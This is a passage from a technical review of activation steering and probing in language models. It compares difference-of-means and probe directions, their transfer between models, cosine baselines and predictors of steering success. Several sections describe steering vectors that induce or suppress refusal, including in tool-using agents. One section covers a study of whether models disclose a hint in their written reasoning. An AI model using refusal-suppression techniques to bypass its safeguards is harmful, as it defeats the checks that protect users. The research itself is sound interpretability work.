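Sadeghi and Becker tested the family on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, they used right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions and counted steering as effective if it raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured whether steering made positive words more probable than negative ones after "Overall, the experience was".

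A direction could have a larger effect just by disturbing the model more, so they also compared the directions at the same side effect, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. They steered with each direction at six strengths and interpolated to estimate its effect at the same small divergence, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 depending on the model and concept. They set this level using the difference of means, but the best steering direction was still at 3τ or above when they compared the directions at a quarter to four times the level.

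The table lists the ranges of k that were indistinguishable from the best value in the data. The last two columns show the steering effect at k = τ as a share of the effect of the difference of means. "Matched" refers to a later control that used the same kind of text for the probe and the steering experiment.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best k for detecting | Best k for steering | Effect at τ, original | Effect at τ, matched |
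|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness in layer 4 of Llama, where the difference of means didn't steer at all. For truthfulness, the direction at τ steered 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means.

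Gemma's difference of means, by contrast, was a weak detector, with an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Adding it still changed the model's answers, so selecting directions only by how well they detect a behavior would have excluded it.

Most of these results fit a simple approximation in which only the part of a push along the difference of means affects the behavior. A direction's effect relative to that of the difference of means is then the cosine between the two directions times the ratio of their allowed strengths. At the probe end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as along the difference of means, which wasn't enough to make up for the angle. Across the family, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but the approximation underestimated the effects in Gemma and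 some of those for sentiment.

### The unstable result for sentiment

Sentiment at first looked different. The best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56% better. Sadeghi and Becker chose that direction on one set of reviews and tested it on another, so overfitting to the test set doesn't explain the gain.

Much of the gain came from a difference between the texts. The detector's input was the first 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompt contained only 24 words followed by the unfinished sentence. When the detector was given the steering prompt instead, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at τ then steered only 22 to 54% as strongly as the difference of means, much as it had for truthfulness. So a difference of means computed on one kind of text may steer poorly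 on another, even when the concept is the same.

For truthfulness, the matched control removed an instruction from the steering prompt. In Gemma, this cut the effect of the difference of means from 0.56 to 0.19, which is why the direction at τ looks strong by comparison in the table. Even with this control, the best detector and the best steering direction were in different parts of the family.

The exact optimum for steering also depended on the kind of edit. When Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations toward a direction instead of adding it, the best steering directions lay between 3τ and 32τ. In the four cases where rotation could reach the chosen side effect, these directions were still closer to the difference of means than the best detectors were. The evidence is strong that the best directions for steering and detection differ, but no value of k is best for steering in general.

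Their measure of steering is also limited. Steering can raise the probability of the true answer without changing which answer the model gives, and an intervention that barely affects Wikipedia sentences might still disrupt the task itself.

### Carrying directions to another model

A direction found in one model has no meaning in another, because the two models have different activation spaces. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran pairs of models on 12,800 neutral texts and fitted a linear map between their activations. Suppose that M is the matrix that predicts model B's activations from model A's, and N is the matrix for the reverse prediction. Adding δ to A's activation changes the prediction for B by Mδ, so a steering direction transfers as

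δ_B = M δ_A

A detector has to keep its scores instead. Replacing h_A with its prediction from h_B gives

w_A·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw_A)·h_B + constant

so the transferred detector is Nᵀw_A. Detectors and steering directions therefore need different transfer rules. When Sadeghi and Becker carried detectors into Gemma with the rule for steering, they lost nearly all of their accuracy above chance.

With the right rules, a transferred detector kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own detector. A transferred difference of means kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the detector in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that models are more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed.

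But the evidence for that is modest. AUROC changes little near its maximum, even when the classes become less separated. Detectors kept 65 to 79% of the distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations, and by that measure they did better in only 9 of 12 comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than the neutral ones, so some of the loss may come from the maps. The 12 comparisons involve only three models, so one unusual model can affect many of them.

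Cosine similarity was again a poor guide to steering strength. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference of means, but they steered 72% and 70% as strongly as it did. Most of Gemma's difference of means seems to lie along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

### Why the difference of means backfired

Sadeghi and Becker's third concept, "unknown", is the closest comparison with the invented entities. Each model answered 4,000 factual questions six times and was allowed to say "I don't know". The positives were the questions it never answered correctly, and the negatives were the rest.

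Adding the difference of means made the models abstain more, as intended. On wrong answers that a model rarely repeated, abstention rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Adding a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. On wrong answers that a model gave consistently, the difference of means raised abstention by only 2 to 5 points.

The labels probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the model had already abstained on between 68 and 92% of the positives. Their difference of means therefore points mostly from questions the model answers correctly toward questions it answers with "I don't know". In the invented-entity data, the positives are questions about things that don't exist, and Gemma 2-2B fabricates answers to about 70% of them. Moving an activation toward that group's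 average moves it toward a state in which the model usually makes something up.

The measurements fit this account. Near the end of the network, the invented entities scored lower along the refusal direction than the real ones, so the difference of means has a small component pointing away from refusal. This difference would correspond to the detector with the minus sign in the example with w and u.

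The dictionary feature that Ferrando and colleagues found complicates this account, because they also chose it using entity labels, yet it did produce refusals. But they used activations at the entity's name in a middle layer, which may encode that the name is unfamiliar but not yet how the model will answer. A difference of means taken at the last token of the question combines that information with whatever the model is about to say. Intervening in a late layer could also weaken the effect. In Llama, the effect of the difference of means on truthfulness fell from 0.33 in layer 14 to 0.01 in layer 28. The late layer could therefore explain why an intervention had no effect, but not why it had the opposite effect.

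The explanation based on labels would be fairly easy to test. One could take only the questions about invented entities and subtract the average activation on those the model answers from the average on those it refuses. If the labels caused the reversal, adding this difference should make the model refuse more. Galeone and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and Sadeghi and Becker didn't compute their direction from wrong answers alone, which would have been a complementary test.

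## Do different methods find the same direction?

The last two studies both used the difference of means but got opposite effects because their examples differed. When researchers run two methods on the same behavior in the same model, they usually compare the resulting directions by the cosine of the angle between them. Published values range from −0.54 to 0.99. A high cosine does not guarantee that both methods have found something real in the model, nor does a low one guarantee that at least one of them has missed it.

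### Cosines in thousands of dimensions

In three dimensions, half of all random pairs of directions have a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5, but almost none do in a residual stream, which has far more dimensions. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the other direction. The squares of that direction's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

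A cosine of 0.1 is therefore far larger than chance would produce, but the two directions are still 84 degrees apart. The squared cosine is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other: 1% for a cosine of 0.1, 25% for 0.5, 64% for 0.8 and 98% for 0.99.

The chance level of 1/√d applies when all directions are equally likely, which isn't true of directions computed from activations. If the activations vary mainly along 100 directions, two unrelated directions computed from them will typically have a cosine of about 0.1.

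Shared examples can raise the baseline much further, which may partly explain the typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between the 11 refusal directions mentioned earlier. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed nearly all of these by subtracting the average of a shared pool of harmless prompts. If this average and the averages for two kinds of refused prompt are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two difference vectors then meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common. The real geometry is more complicated, because some of the 11 directions were nearly perpendicular and the safety-related ones clustered together. Still, a cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence of a shared mechanism here.

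Sampling noise works in the other direction. If m is the true difference of means, T the total variance within a class and n the number of examples per class, two estimates from separate samples have a cosine of about

1 / (1 + 2T / (n|m|²))

With T = 25|m|² and 50 examples per class, applying the same method twice to the same behavior would produce two directions with a cosine of only 0.5. Without this baseline, a cosine between directions from different methods is hard to interpret. Researchers can estimate the baseline by splitting their data in half and comparing the directions from each half.

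### Means and probes

The difference of means and logistic regression often find nearly the same direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, the two methods' directions for compassion had cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99. For honesty, the average was 0.94 in Llama-3.3-70B but 0.80 in Qwen3.6-27B, where the classes overlapped more.

This pattern has a geometric explanation. When a plane can separate the classes, logistic regression tends toward the separator with the widest margin, whose direction follows the shortest line between the two clouds of activations. If the clouds are small compared with the gap between them, that line is nearly parallel to the difference of means, which connects their centers. When the clouds overlap, the probe can classify better by giving less weight to noisy directions. The paper suggests that logistic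 regression may be preferable in such cases, but its steering experiments used only the probe direction, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest the opposite for steering.

The number of examples matters too. These probes had only 50 training scenarios per trait, each with two answers, in a space of thousands of dimensions. With so few examples, the two formulas can agree even when there is nothing to find. Take n examples in all, consisting of pure noise of equal size in every one of d dimensions, and label half of them positive at random. A least-squares classifier, a close relative of logistic regression, can fit every label exactly, and its direction has a cosine of about

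√(1 − n/d)

with the difference of means. For 100 examples and 8,192 dimensions, that is 0.99. The two methods agree because they are fitting the same noise. Real activations vary along fewer directions, which lowers the figure (to 0.71 with 200 equally noisy ones), so the compassion result probably does reflect a real difference between the classes. Repeating the comparison with shuffled labels would show how much of the agreement comes for free.

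A 2023 test with far more data got a different result. Researchers computed directions in Llama-2-7B-Chat from about 6,800 pairs of everyday scenarios, with one scenario in each pair more pleasant than the other. They compared the difference of means, logistic regression, PCA, PCA on the differences within pairs, and k-means clustering. They also tried subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love". At layer 15, most of these directions had high cosines with each other, but logistic regression had a low cosine with all the others. The pairs outnumbered the 4,096 dimensions and the classes overlapped, so the probe had enough data to move away from the difference of means and could get a better fit by doing so.

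The outlier was the most accurate classifier, at about 83%. "Love" minus "Hate" reached 78%, and random directions reached about 60% in later layers, partly because the researchers used the labels to choose each direction's sign. To test steering, they added every direction at the same length and scored the sentiment of the text that followed. Most methods worked, but logistic regression did clearly worse than the others in later layers.

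The methods differed much more when their directions were removed, even for directions that had similar cosines and steered similarly. The researchers projected each direction out of the activations and trained a new classifier on separate data. Removing the difference of means hurt this classifier about as much as LEACE did, and PCA on the paired differences also did well. Removing the ordinary PCA or k-means direction only had a visible effect on test accuracy. Removing the logistic regression direction, or "Love" minus "Hate", made no noticeable difference.

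### Five methods for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, reported the cosines between the directions found by several methods. Their examples were film reviews from a template in which only an adjective and a verb changed. Besides the usual formulas, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping the activations' components along it between a positive and a negative review changes the model's prediction as much as possible.

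The table shows each direction's cosine similarity with the difference of means in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and how accurately the direction separated positive from negative words there. The last two columns show how often such a swap reversed the predicted sentiment in Pythia-1.4B, first on template reviews and then on real ones.

| Method | Cosine with difference of means | Word accuracy | Reversals, template reviews | Reversals, real reviews |
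|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.00 | 80% | 82% | 17% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 89% | 86% | 17% |
| PCA | 0.95 | 81% | 73% | 12% |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.87 | 86% | 100% | 54% |
| k-means | 0.83 | 78% | 73% | 15% |
| Random | 0.01 | – | 0% | 1% |

PCA and k-means found sentiment without labels because little else varied in the templated text. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five directions are noisy approximations of a single one. That seems reasonable for this dataset, but the methods that agree most closely aren't the most effective. On real reviews, the direction trained on its effects reversed about three times as many predictions as any of the others. Several methods applied to the same 60 or so adjectives can share an error that comparing their directions won't detect.

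### Different directions with similar effects

Other studies report different directions with similar effects. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-3B, directions from k-means, PCA and singular value decomposition (SVD) could all induce refusal when added and suppress it when ablated. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the k-means and SVD directions controlled refusal effectively.

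They describe the directions as distinct but don't report the cosines between them. K-means with a single cluster returns the mean of the paired differences. SVD doesn't subtract that mean, so when the mean is large, SVD's first vector also lies close to it. The two methods that worked in both models may therefore have found nearly the same direction. PCA's success in Qwen is more interesting because PCA subtracts the mean first.

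In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) compared the difference of means with the first principal component for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. They then steered with each vector, scored the text with automatic classifiers, and computed Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Cohen's d was below 0.2, which they count as negligible, in eight of ten comparisons, and at most 0.25 in the other two.

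In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied whether models disclose using a hint. They added a cue such as "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C" to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. The cue always pointed to a wrong answer. They built four steering vectors to make the model mention the cue. Two were differences of means, one from the model's own reasoning and one from templates. They trained the other two by gradient descent to make suitable completions more probable.

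The two mean differences had a cosine of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. The optimized vectors were nearly perpendicular to the mean differences in all three models, with cosines no larger than 0.04. Yet all four vectors had similar effects. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, each raised the share of Gemma-3 12B's answers that mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points.

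### The non-identifiability argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath offer a general reason to expect such results. A small push v changes the model's next-token scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. Suppose there is a vector u with Ju = 0, so that adding it changes nothing. Then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of u works equally well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and no experiment on the model's outputs can tell which of them is "the" direction for the behavior. In statistical terms, the direction is not identifiable.

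The argument assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal the trait, and that steering has some effect. These assumptions don't guarantee that a suitable u exists. J has one row for each vocabulary token and one column for each dimension of the stream. The rows far outnumber the columns, so u = 0 may be the only solution to Ju = 0. J also changes with the prompt, and u would have to be inert for every prompt.

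Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inert directions by counting the dimensions along which activations vary noticeably over 200 prompts, and found between 57 and 139 such dimensions. But activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so most of the space would look empty in any large model. The directions along which activations vary also aren't necessarily the ones later layers respond to, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified the connection.

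An approximate version of the argument is more plausible, since later layers tend to dampen random disturbances. Adding a random perpendicular vector three times as long as the steering vector v would then produce a vector whose cosine with v is only 0.32 but whose effect is similar. Both vectors would still share the part that produces the behavior, so their low cosine wouldn't mean that the model has two ways of producing it.

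The cosine of −0.54 for sentiment in Llama is hard to explain by differences in the vectors' inert parts, which don't affect the behavior. Suppose two unit vectors share an active part r and differ only in their inert parts. Their cosine is then at least 2|r|² − 1, so a cosine of −0.54 requires |r|² to be at most 0.23 and the inert parts to point largely in opposite directions, which they have no obvious reason to do. It seems more likely that neither vector had much effect on the measured sentiment.

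### Weak effects, coarse scores and general disturbance

Two vectors that do nothing will always look equivalent, so a comparison between them must also include the unsteered model. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behavior, but their tables of effect sizes compare steered outputs only with each other. With 100 test prompts, as in their main experiment, the effect size d has a standard error of about 0.14. A measured value of 0.1 is compatible with a true difference of almost 0.4, so it doesn't establish that the difference is negligible.

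That main experiment compared v with v plus a random perpendicular vector, and the trait scores differed little. But the sum still contains all of v, so we would expect the same result even if v were the only direction that affected the trait.

The perpendicular vectors clearly affected the next-token scores, which suggests that the classifiers missed real changes. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the scores by 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the figures were 113 and 118.

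Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that replacing v with a random vector moves the scores further than adding a perpendicular one does, but geometry alone predicts this. If every vector moves the scores by the same distance s, each in an unrelated direction, then adding a vector changes them by s and replacing one changes them by √2·s, for a ratio of 0.71. In Qwen, the measured ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. The same right-angle calculation, using the measured distances, predicts the effect of replacement to within about 7% in nine of their ten cases.

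In another test, adding a perpendicular vector shifted the truthfulness and agreeableness scores by about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation, so it should usually make a shift measured in standard deviations smaller.

Scoring only whether a model refuses also hides differences between refusal directions. Joad and colleagues chose steering strengths that made the models refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts, so the refusal rates could differ only slightly. But some directions produced refusals that cited policy, while others produced requests for clarification or softer evasions.

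The faithfulness results have a different problem, because Nguyen and colleagues report the cosines between construction methods only for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the Stanford cue. In that setting, steering with the ordinary mean difference raised mentions of the cue in Gemma-3 12B by 6 points, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 9, and had little or no reliable effect on the two smaller models. So the vectors were perpendicular where steering may not have worked at all, and the cosines are unknown for MMLU, where the effects were large and similar.

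Even the MMLU effect may not be specific to these directions. It was 28, 26 and 28 points at strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. It may have stayed flat because it had already reached its maximum, since 89% of the steered answers mentioned the cue, or because any small disturbance is enough. These strengths may be quite low, given that Joad and colleagues used 100 to steer refusal in Gemma-2-9B. On GPQA, steering made 22% of the answers start mentioning the cue and 16% stop, which looks more like general disturbance than control. On MMLU the figures were 29% and 3%, so the changes there were mostly toward mentioning it. Nguyen and colleagues don't report steering with a random direction, which would test whether the choice of vector mattered.

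### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors

A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat avoids most of these objections because the effect was strong and easy to recognize. A researcher started with a vector that made the model answer ordinary requests with computer code, then searched for more vectors at layer 8 that reproduced the first one's effect on layer 16, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Most of the first 800 or so also made the model write code.

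A small component along one true "code" direction doesn't explain why hundreds of these vectors work. The squared cosines between a fixed direction and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so at most 1/c² of those vectors can each have a cosine of c with that direction. To push equally hard along the direction, a vector with a cosine of c must be 1/c times as long as one pointing straight along it. The new vectors had a length of about 20 and the original had a length of 7, which implies a cosine of about 0.35 and allows only eight such vectors.

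The non-identifiability argument doesn't explain them either, because it applies to small pushes. When the researcher shortened new vectors to a length of 7, the model refused as usual. The effect must depend on the nonlinear layers in between. Someone else later tested the vectors on a new prompt. The code vectors had different directions where they were added, but eight layers later, at layer 16, the activations pointed in nearly the same direction whichever code vector was used. Random vectors gave much lower cosines.

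This is good evidence that pushing activations in quite different directions can produce the same behavior. It doesn't show that the model has hundreds of representations of code, since the model may never produce activations like these on its own.

### When agreement is evidence

A high cosine is most informative when the two methods could easily have produced different directions. The cosine of 0.80 between the two mean differences in Gemma-3 12B is informative because one came from the model's own reasoning and the other from templates. A cosine of 0.99 between directions from two formulas fitted to the same hundred activations is less informative, unless shuffling the labels gives a much lower value. Even agreement across separate samples can't rule out a confounder that all the samples share, such as the final punctuation in Llorente-Saguer's harmful requests.

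Similar effects from different directions suggest separate routes to a behavior only if each direction clearly changes the behavior compared with the unsteered model, at strengths where the score is below its ceiling. Random directions with the same side effects should not produce this change. The score should also distinguish relevant kinds of answer, such as a refusal and a request for clarification. If the directions still seem equivalent, researchers can compare the activations they cause in later layers to help test whether they converge, and ablate each direction to help test whether the unsteered model's behavior depends on it.

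Steering requires less agreement between directions than ablation, because increasing the steering strength can compensate for a slightly wrong direction. Ablating a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the intended one leaves about a tenth of the intended component in place, and a new classifier can still use that remainder by giving it a larger weight. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* also reports that in Llama-3.1-70B, the direction that best separated the classes wasn't the one that best controlled the model.

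## Predicting whether an intervention will work

Trying every direction, layer and strength takes a lot of computation, and someone has to score the results. A measurement made before steering could save most of that work. A probe's AUROC only weakly predicts the effect of steering along its direction, and so does the cosine between a detector and a steering direction. Better predictors measure how consistent the activation differences are across contrast pairs, or how later layers change when the activations are perturbed.

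### Agreement among contrast pairs

A difference of means averages many pair differences, and the average is a poor summary if they point in different directions. Braun measured this with directional agreement. Write dᵢ for the difference between the two activations in pair i, and v for the average of all n differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine between them:

A = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

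If the differences all have the same length, A equals the length of v divided by that length, so A falls as the differences cancel out. Unrelated differences still give an A of about 1/√n, or 0.06 for 250 pairs, because each difference is part of the average.

Braun tested the measure on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Braun extracted each direction from 250 pairs that differed only in the answer, then added it to the model's activations while the model answered 500 other questions. Steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher directional agreement tended to have larger average effects and fewer reversals, and both correlations were statistically significant.

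Separability along v also predicted reliability. The measure of separability, d′, is the difference between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. For Gaussian classes with equal spread, a d′ of 3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98. Unlike AUROC, d′ keeps growing after the classes stop overlapping. The scores need to come from v itself, because the Fisher discriminant separated the classes completely even on a dataset where steering worked badly. Complete separation is expected with only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions.

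Directional agreement is less useful for choosing how to write the pairs. Braun tried seven prompt formats, some of which told the model to show or avoid the behavior. With two of these instruction formats, ten pairs usually gave nearly the same direction as 500, but no format clearly produced better steering than the others. A likely reason is that every positive prompt in an instruction format contained the same instruction, which adds the same component to every difference whether or not that component drives the behavior.

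Where the activations come from can still matter a lot. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, steered three models toward topics, styles, refusal and nonsense, changing only the source of the activations. Steering succeeded 47.6% of the time on average with directions from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior, compared with 19.8% for directions averaged over answers that already showed it. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations are those just before the model produces the behavior. Some of Braun's formats also read activations just before the answer, but they had no clear advantage. The results may differ because Braun's models only had to choose an answer, while Ye's wrote free text.

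### Choosing a layer by separability

Separability can also narrow the search for a layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) showed this for sycophancy, corrigibility, survival instinct, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs for each behavior in three models. Hundia and colleagues instead computed d′, a measure of separability, at every layer from the activations they had already used to build the directions.

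In multiple choice, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97%, with 15 runs instead of 110. In free text, the top three achieved a median of 90 to 100%, depending on which tokens the activations came from.

Some of the layer choices were poor, which the medians don't show. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the top layer raised the success rate from 36% to 48%, while the best layer reached 80%. For sycophancy in the same model, steering at the selected layers lowered the success rate from 86% to 82%. But each test set had only 50 questions, so a four-point change is a difference of two answers.

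Hundia and colleagues also tested whether an example's position along v predicts whether steering will work on it. It did for multiple-choice datasets with high d′, but results in free text were inconsistent. The measure is therefore more useful for choosing a layer than for deciding which conversations to steer.

A high d′ doesn't guarantee success for a new concept, either, as the backfiring difference of means for invented entities showed.

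### What the output layer can read

In April 2026, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* proposed a predictor based on the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer. For a set of prompts that each have one correct next token, the measure is

A_lin(l) = the share of prompts for which the correct token ranks first at layer l

This check needs one run of the model per prompt and no training. The reasoning is that adding a direction v near the end of the network changes the token scores by roughly what the output layer would compute from v alone. If the output layer can already decode the concept from a layer's activations, adding the difference-of-means direction at that layer is likely to raise the right token's score.

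The main test used 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and consistent prompt templates. In five models, the highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across concepts. Within a concept, the correlation across layers was 0.63 to 0.92. When the concepts differed in prompt format and number of answers, the correlation across concepts was only 0.18.

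The high correlations are also partly due to concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, and 0.84 to 0.93 in three other models.

A model can represent a concept well before its output layer can decode it. For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, A_lin never exceeded 0.28, but a small neural network trained to adjust the activation before it reached the output layer recovered every answer. For sequences such as days of the week, this network recovered more than half of the answers at layer 1, while A_lin stayed below 0.1 until layer 19. The gap between the network's accuracy and A_lin was wide in the middle layers, which would explain why the difference of means had no effect there.

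The paper describes such concepts as nonlinearly encoded, which may be too strong. A logistic probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. So at least part of the information is linearly encoded, but along directions the output layer doesn't use.

A low A_lin doesn't rule out steering, because later layers can convert a direction into something the output layer can read. Applying the dictionary feature for unknown entities at a middle layer made the same model refuse. The paper's rule of thumb is that steering will have a negligible effect if A_lin stays below 0.05 and is likely to work above 0.1. This rule therefore applies mainly to differences of means on tasks like the ones the paper tested.

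A high A_lin isn't sufficient for steering to work, either. For one gender-based concept, A_lin was 0.50, but steering raised the target's probability by only 1.2 percentage points because that probability was already about 40%. For odd and even numbers, A_lin was 0.27 and the increase was 0.3 points. The word "odd" ranked only 13,440th among the tokens that the steering direction promoted. For geography, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin produced 0.1% of the effect of steering three layers earlier.

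The need for a single correct token is a bigger obstacle for behaviors. Hundia and colleagues note that sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility have no such token, so they used d′.

### From chat to agents

Researchers usually tune steering in short chats, but models increasingly work as agents that call tools over many turns. In July 2026, Pinto's *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* compared the two settings, using directions that induced or suppressed refusal. Pinto varied the strength of each direction and estimated the point at which steering reached half its full effect. The table shows the six cases that passed the checks for measurement problems. Units of strength differ between models, so only the ratios are comparable.

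| Model and goal | Half-effect strength, chat | Half-effect strength, agent | Agent / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B, suppress | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppress | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

Most of the agents needed a weaker intervention. Llama was the one clear exception, but that result is uncertain because the interval for its shift included zero under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths.

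A comparison at a single strength would not have shown this pattern. In Llama, the effect on the agent ranged from 7% of the effect in chat at one strength to 111% at another. The ratio is extreme when only one curve has started to rise, and close to 1 once both have leveled off. Pinto found ratios both above and below 1 in each of the five cases where this comparison was possible.

Pinto also tested whether A_lin predicts the shift between chat and agent. On four model families, its R² was −312.9, meaning its squared error was about 314 times that of always guessing the average shift. Nobody had proposed A_lin for this purpose, so this doesn't contradict the results on single-token tasks. Pinto's own predictor had an R² of 0.999 on the same four families, but then predicted a shift in the wrong direction for the next model, Gemma-3-12B. A nearly perfect fit to only four data points is weak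 evidence. For now, anyone who wants to steer an agent should tune the strength on the agent itself.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The predictors described so far correlate with an intervention's success, and the correlations have plausible explanations. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) instead start from the intervention's effect and split it into three factors. They define the expression of a concept as the total probability of the next tokens that express it, which for refusal might include "cannot" and "won't".

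Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. As in the non-identifiability argument, a small push v changes the token scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of their derivatives. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then changes the probability of token i by about

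pᵢ [(Jv)ᵢ − m]

where m is the average of Jv, weighted by p. A token gains probability only if its score rises by more than this average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and Jv, again weighted by p. Since a covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation,

change in expression ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The first factor is capacity, which measures how unevenly the push changes the token scores. A push has no capacity if it doesn't affect later layers or if it raises every score by the same amount.

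The second factor, responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is largest at q = 0.5 and small when the concept is very improbable or almost certain.

The third factor, alignment, is the correlation between how much each token's score changes and whether the token belongs to the concept's set. If alignment is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

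For example, a model has just written "I" and gives probabilities of 0.2 to "cannot", 0.4 to "will" and 0.4 to "think". Only "cannot" expresses refusal, so r = (1, 0, 0). A unit push changes the three scores by 2, 0 and −1, respectively. The weighted average of these changes is 0.2 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0, and their variance is 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2, so the capacity is √1.2 ≈ 1.10. Responsiveness is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.40. The covariance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.40, so the alignment is 0.40 / (1.10 × 0.40) ≈ 0.91.

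The predicted effect is therefore 0.40 per unit of strength. At a strength of 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 4 percentage points in the probability of "cannot", and the exact softmax calculation gives 4.3. The other rows change one input at a time.

| Case | Probabilities | Score changes | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original push | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 2, 0, −1 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
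| Weaker effect on scores | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0, −0.1 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Refusal improbable | 0.002, 0.499, 0.499 | 2, 0, −1 | 0.51 | 0.045 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| Push toward "will" | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 2, −1 | 1.36 | 0.40 | −0.15 | −0.08 |

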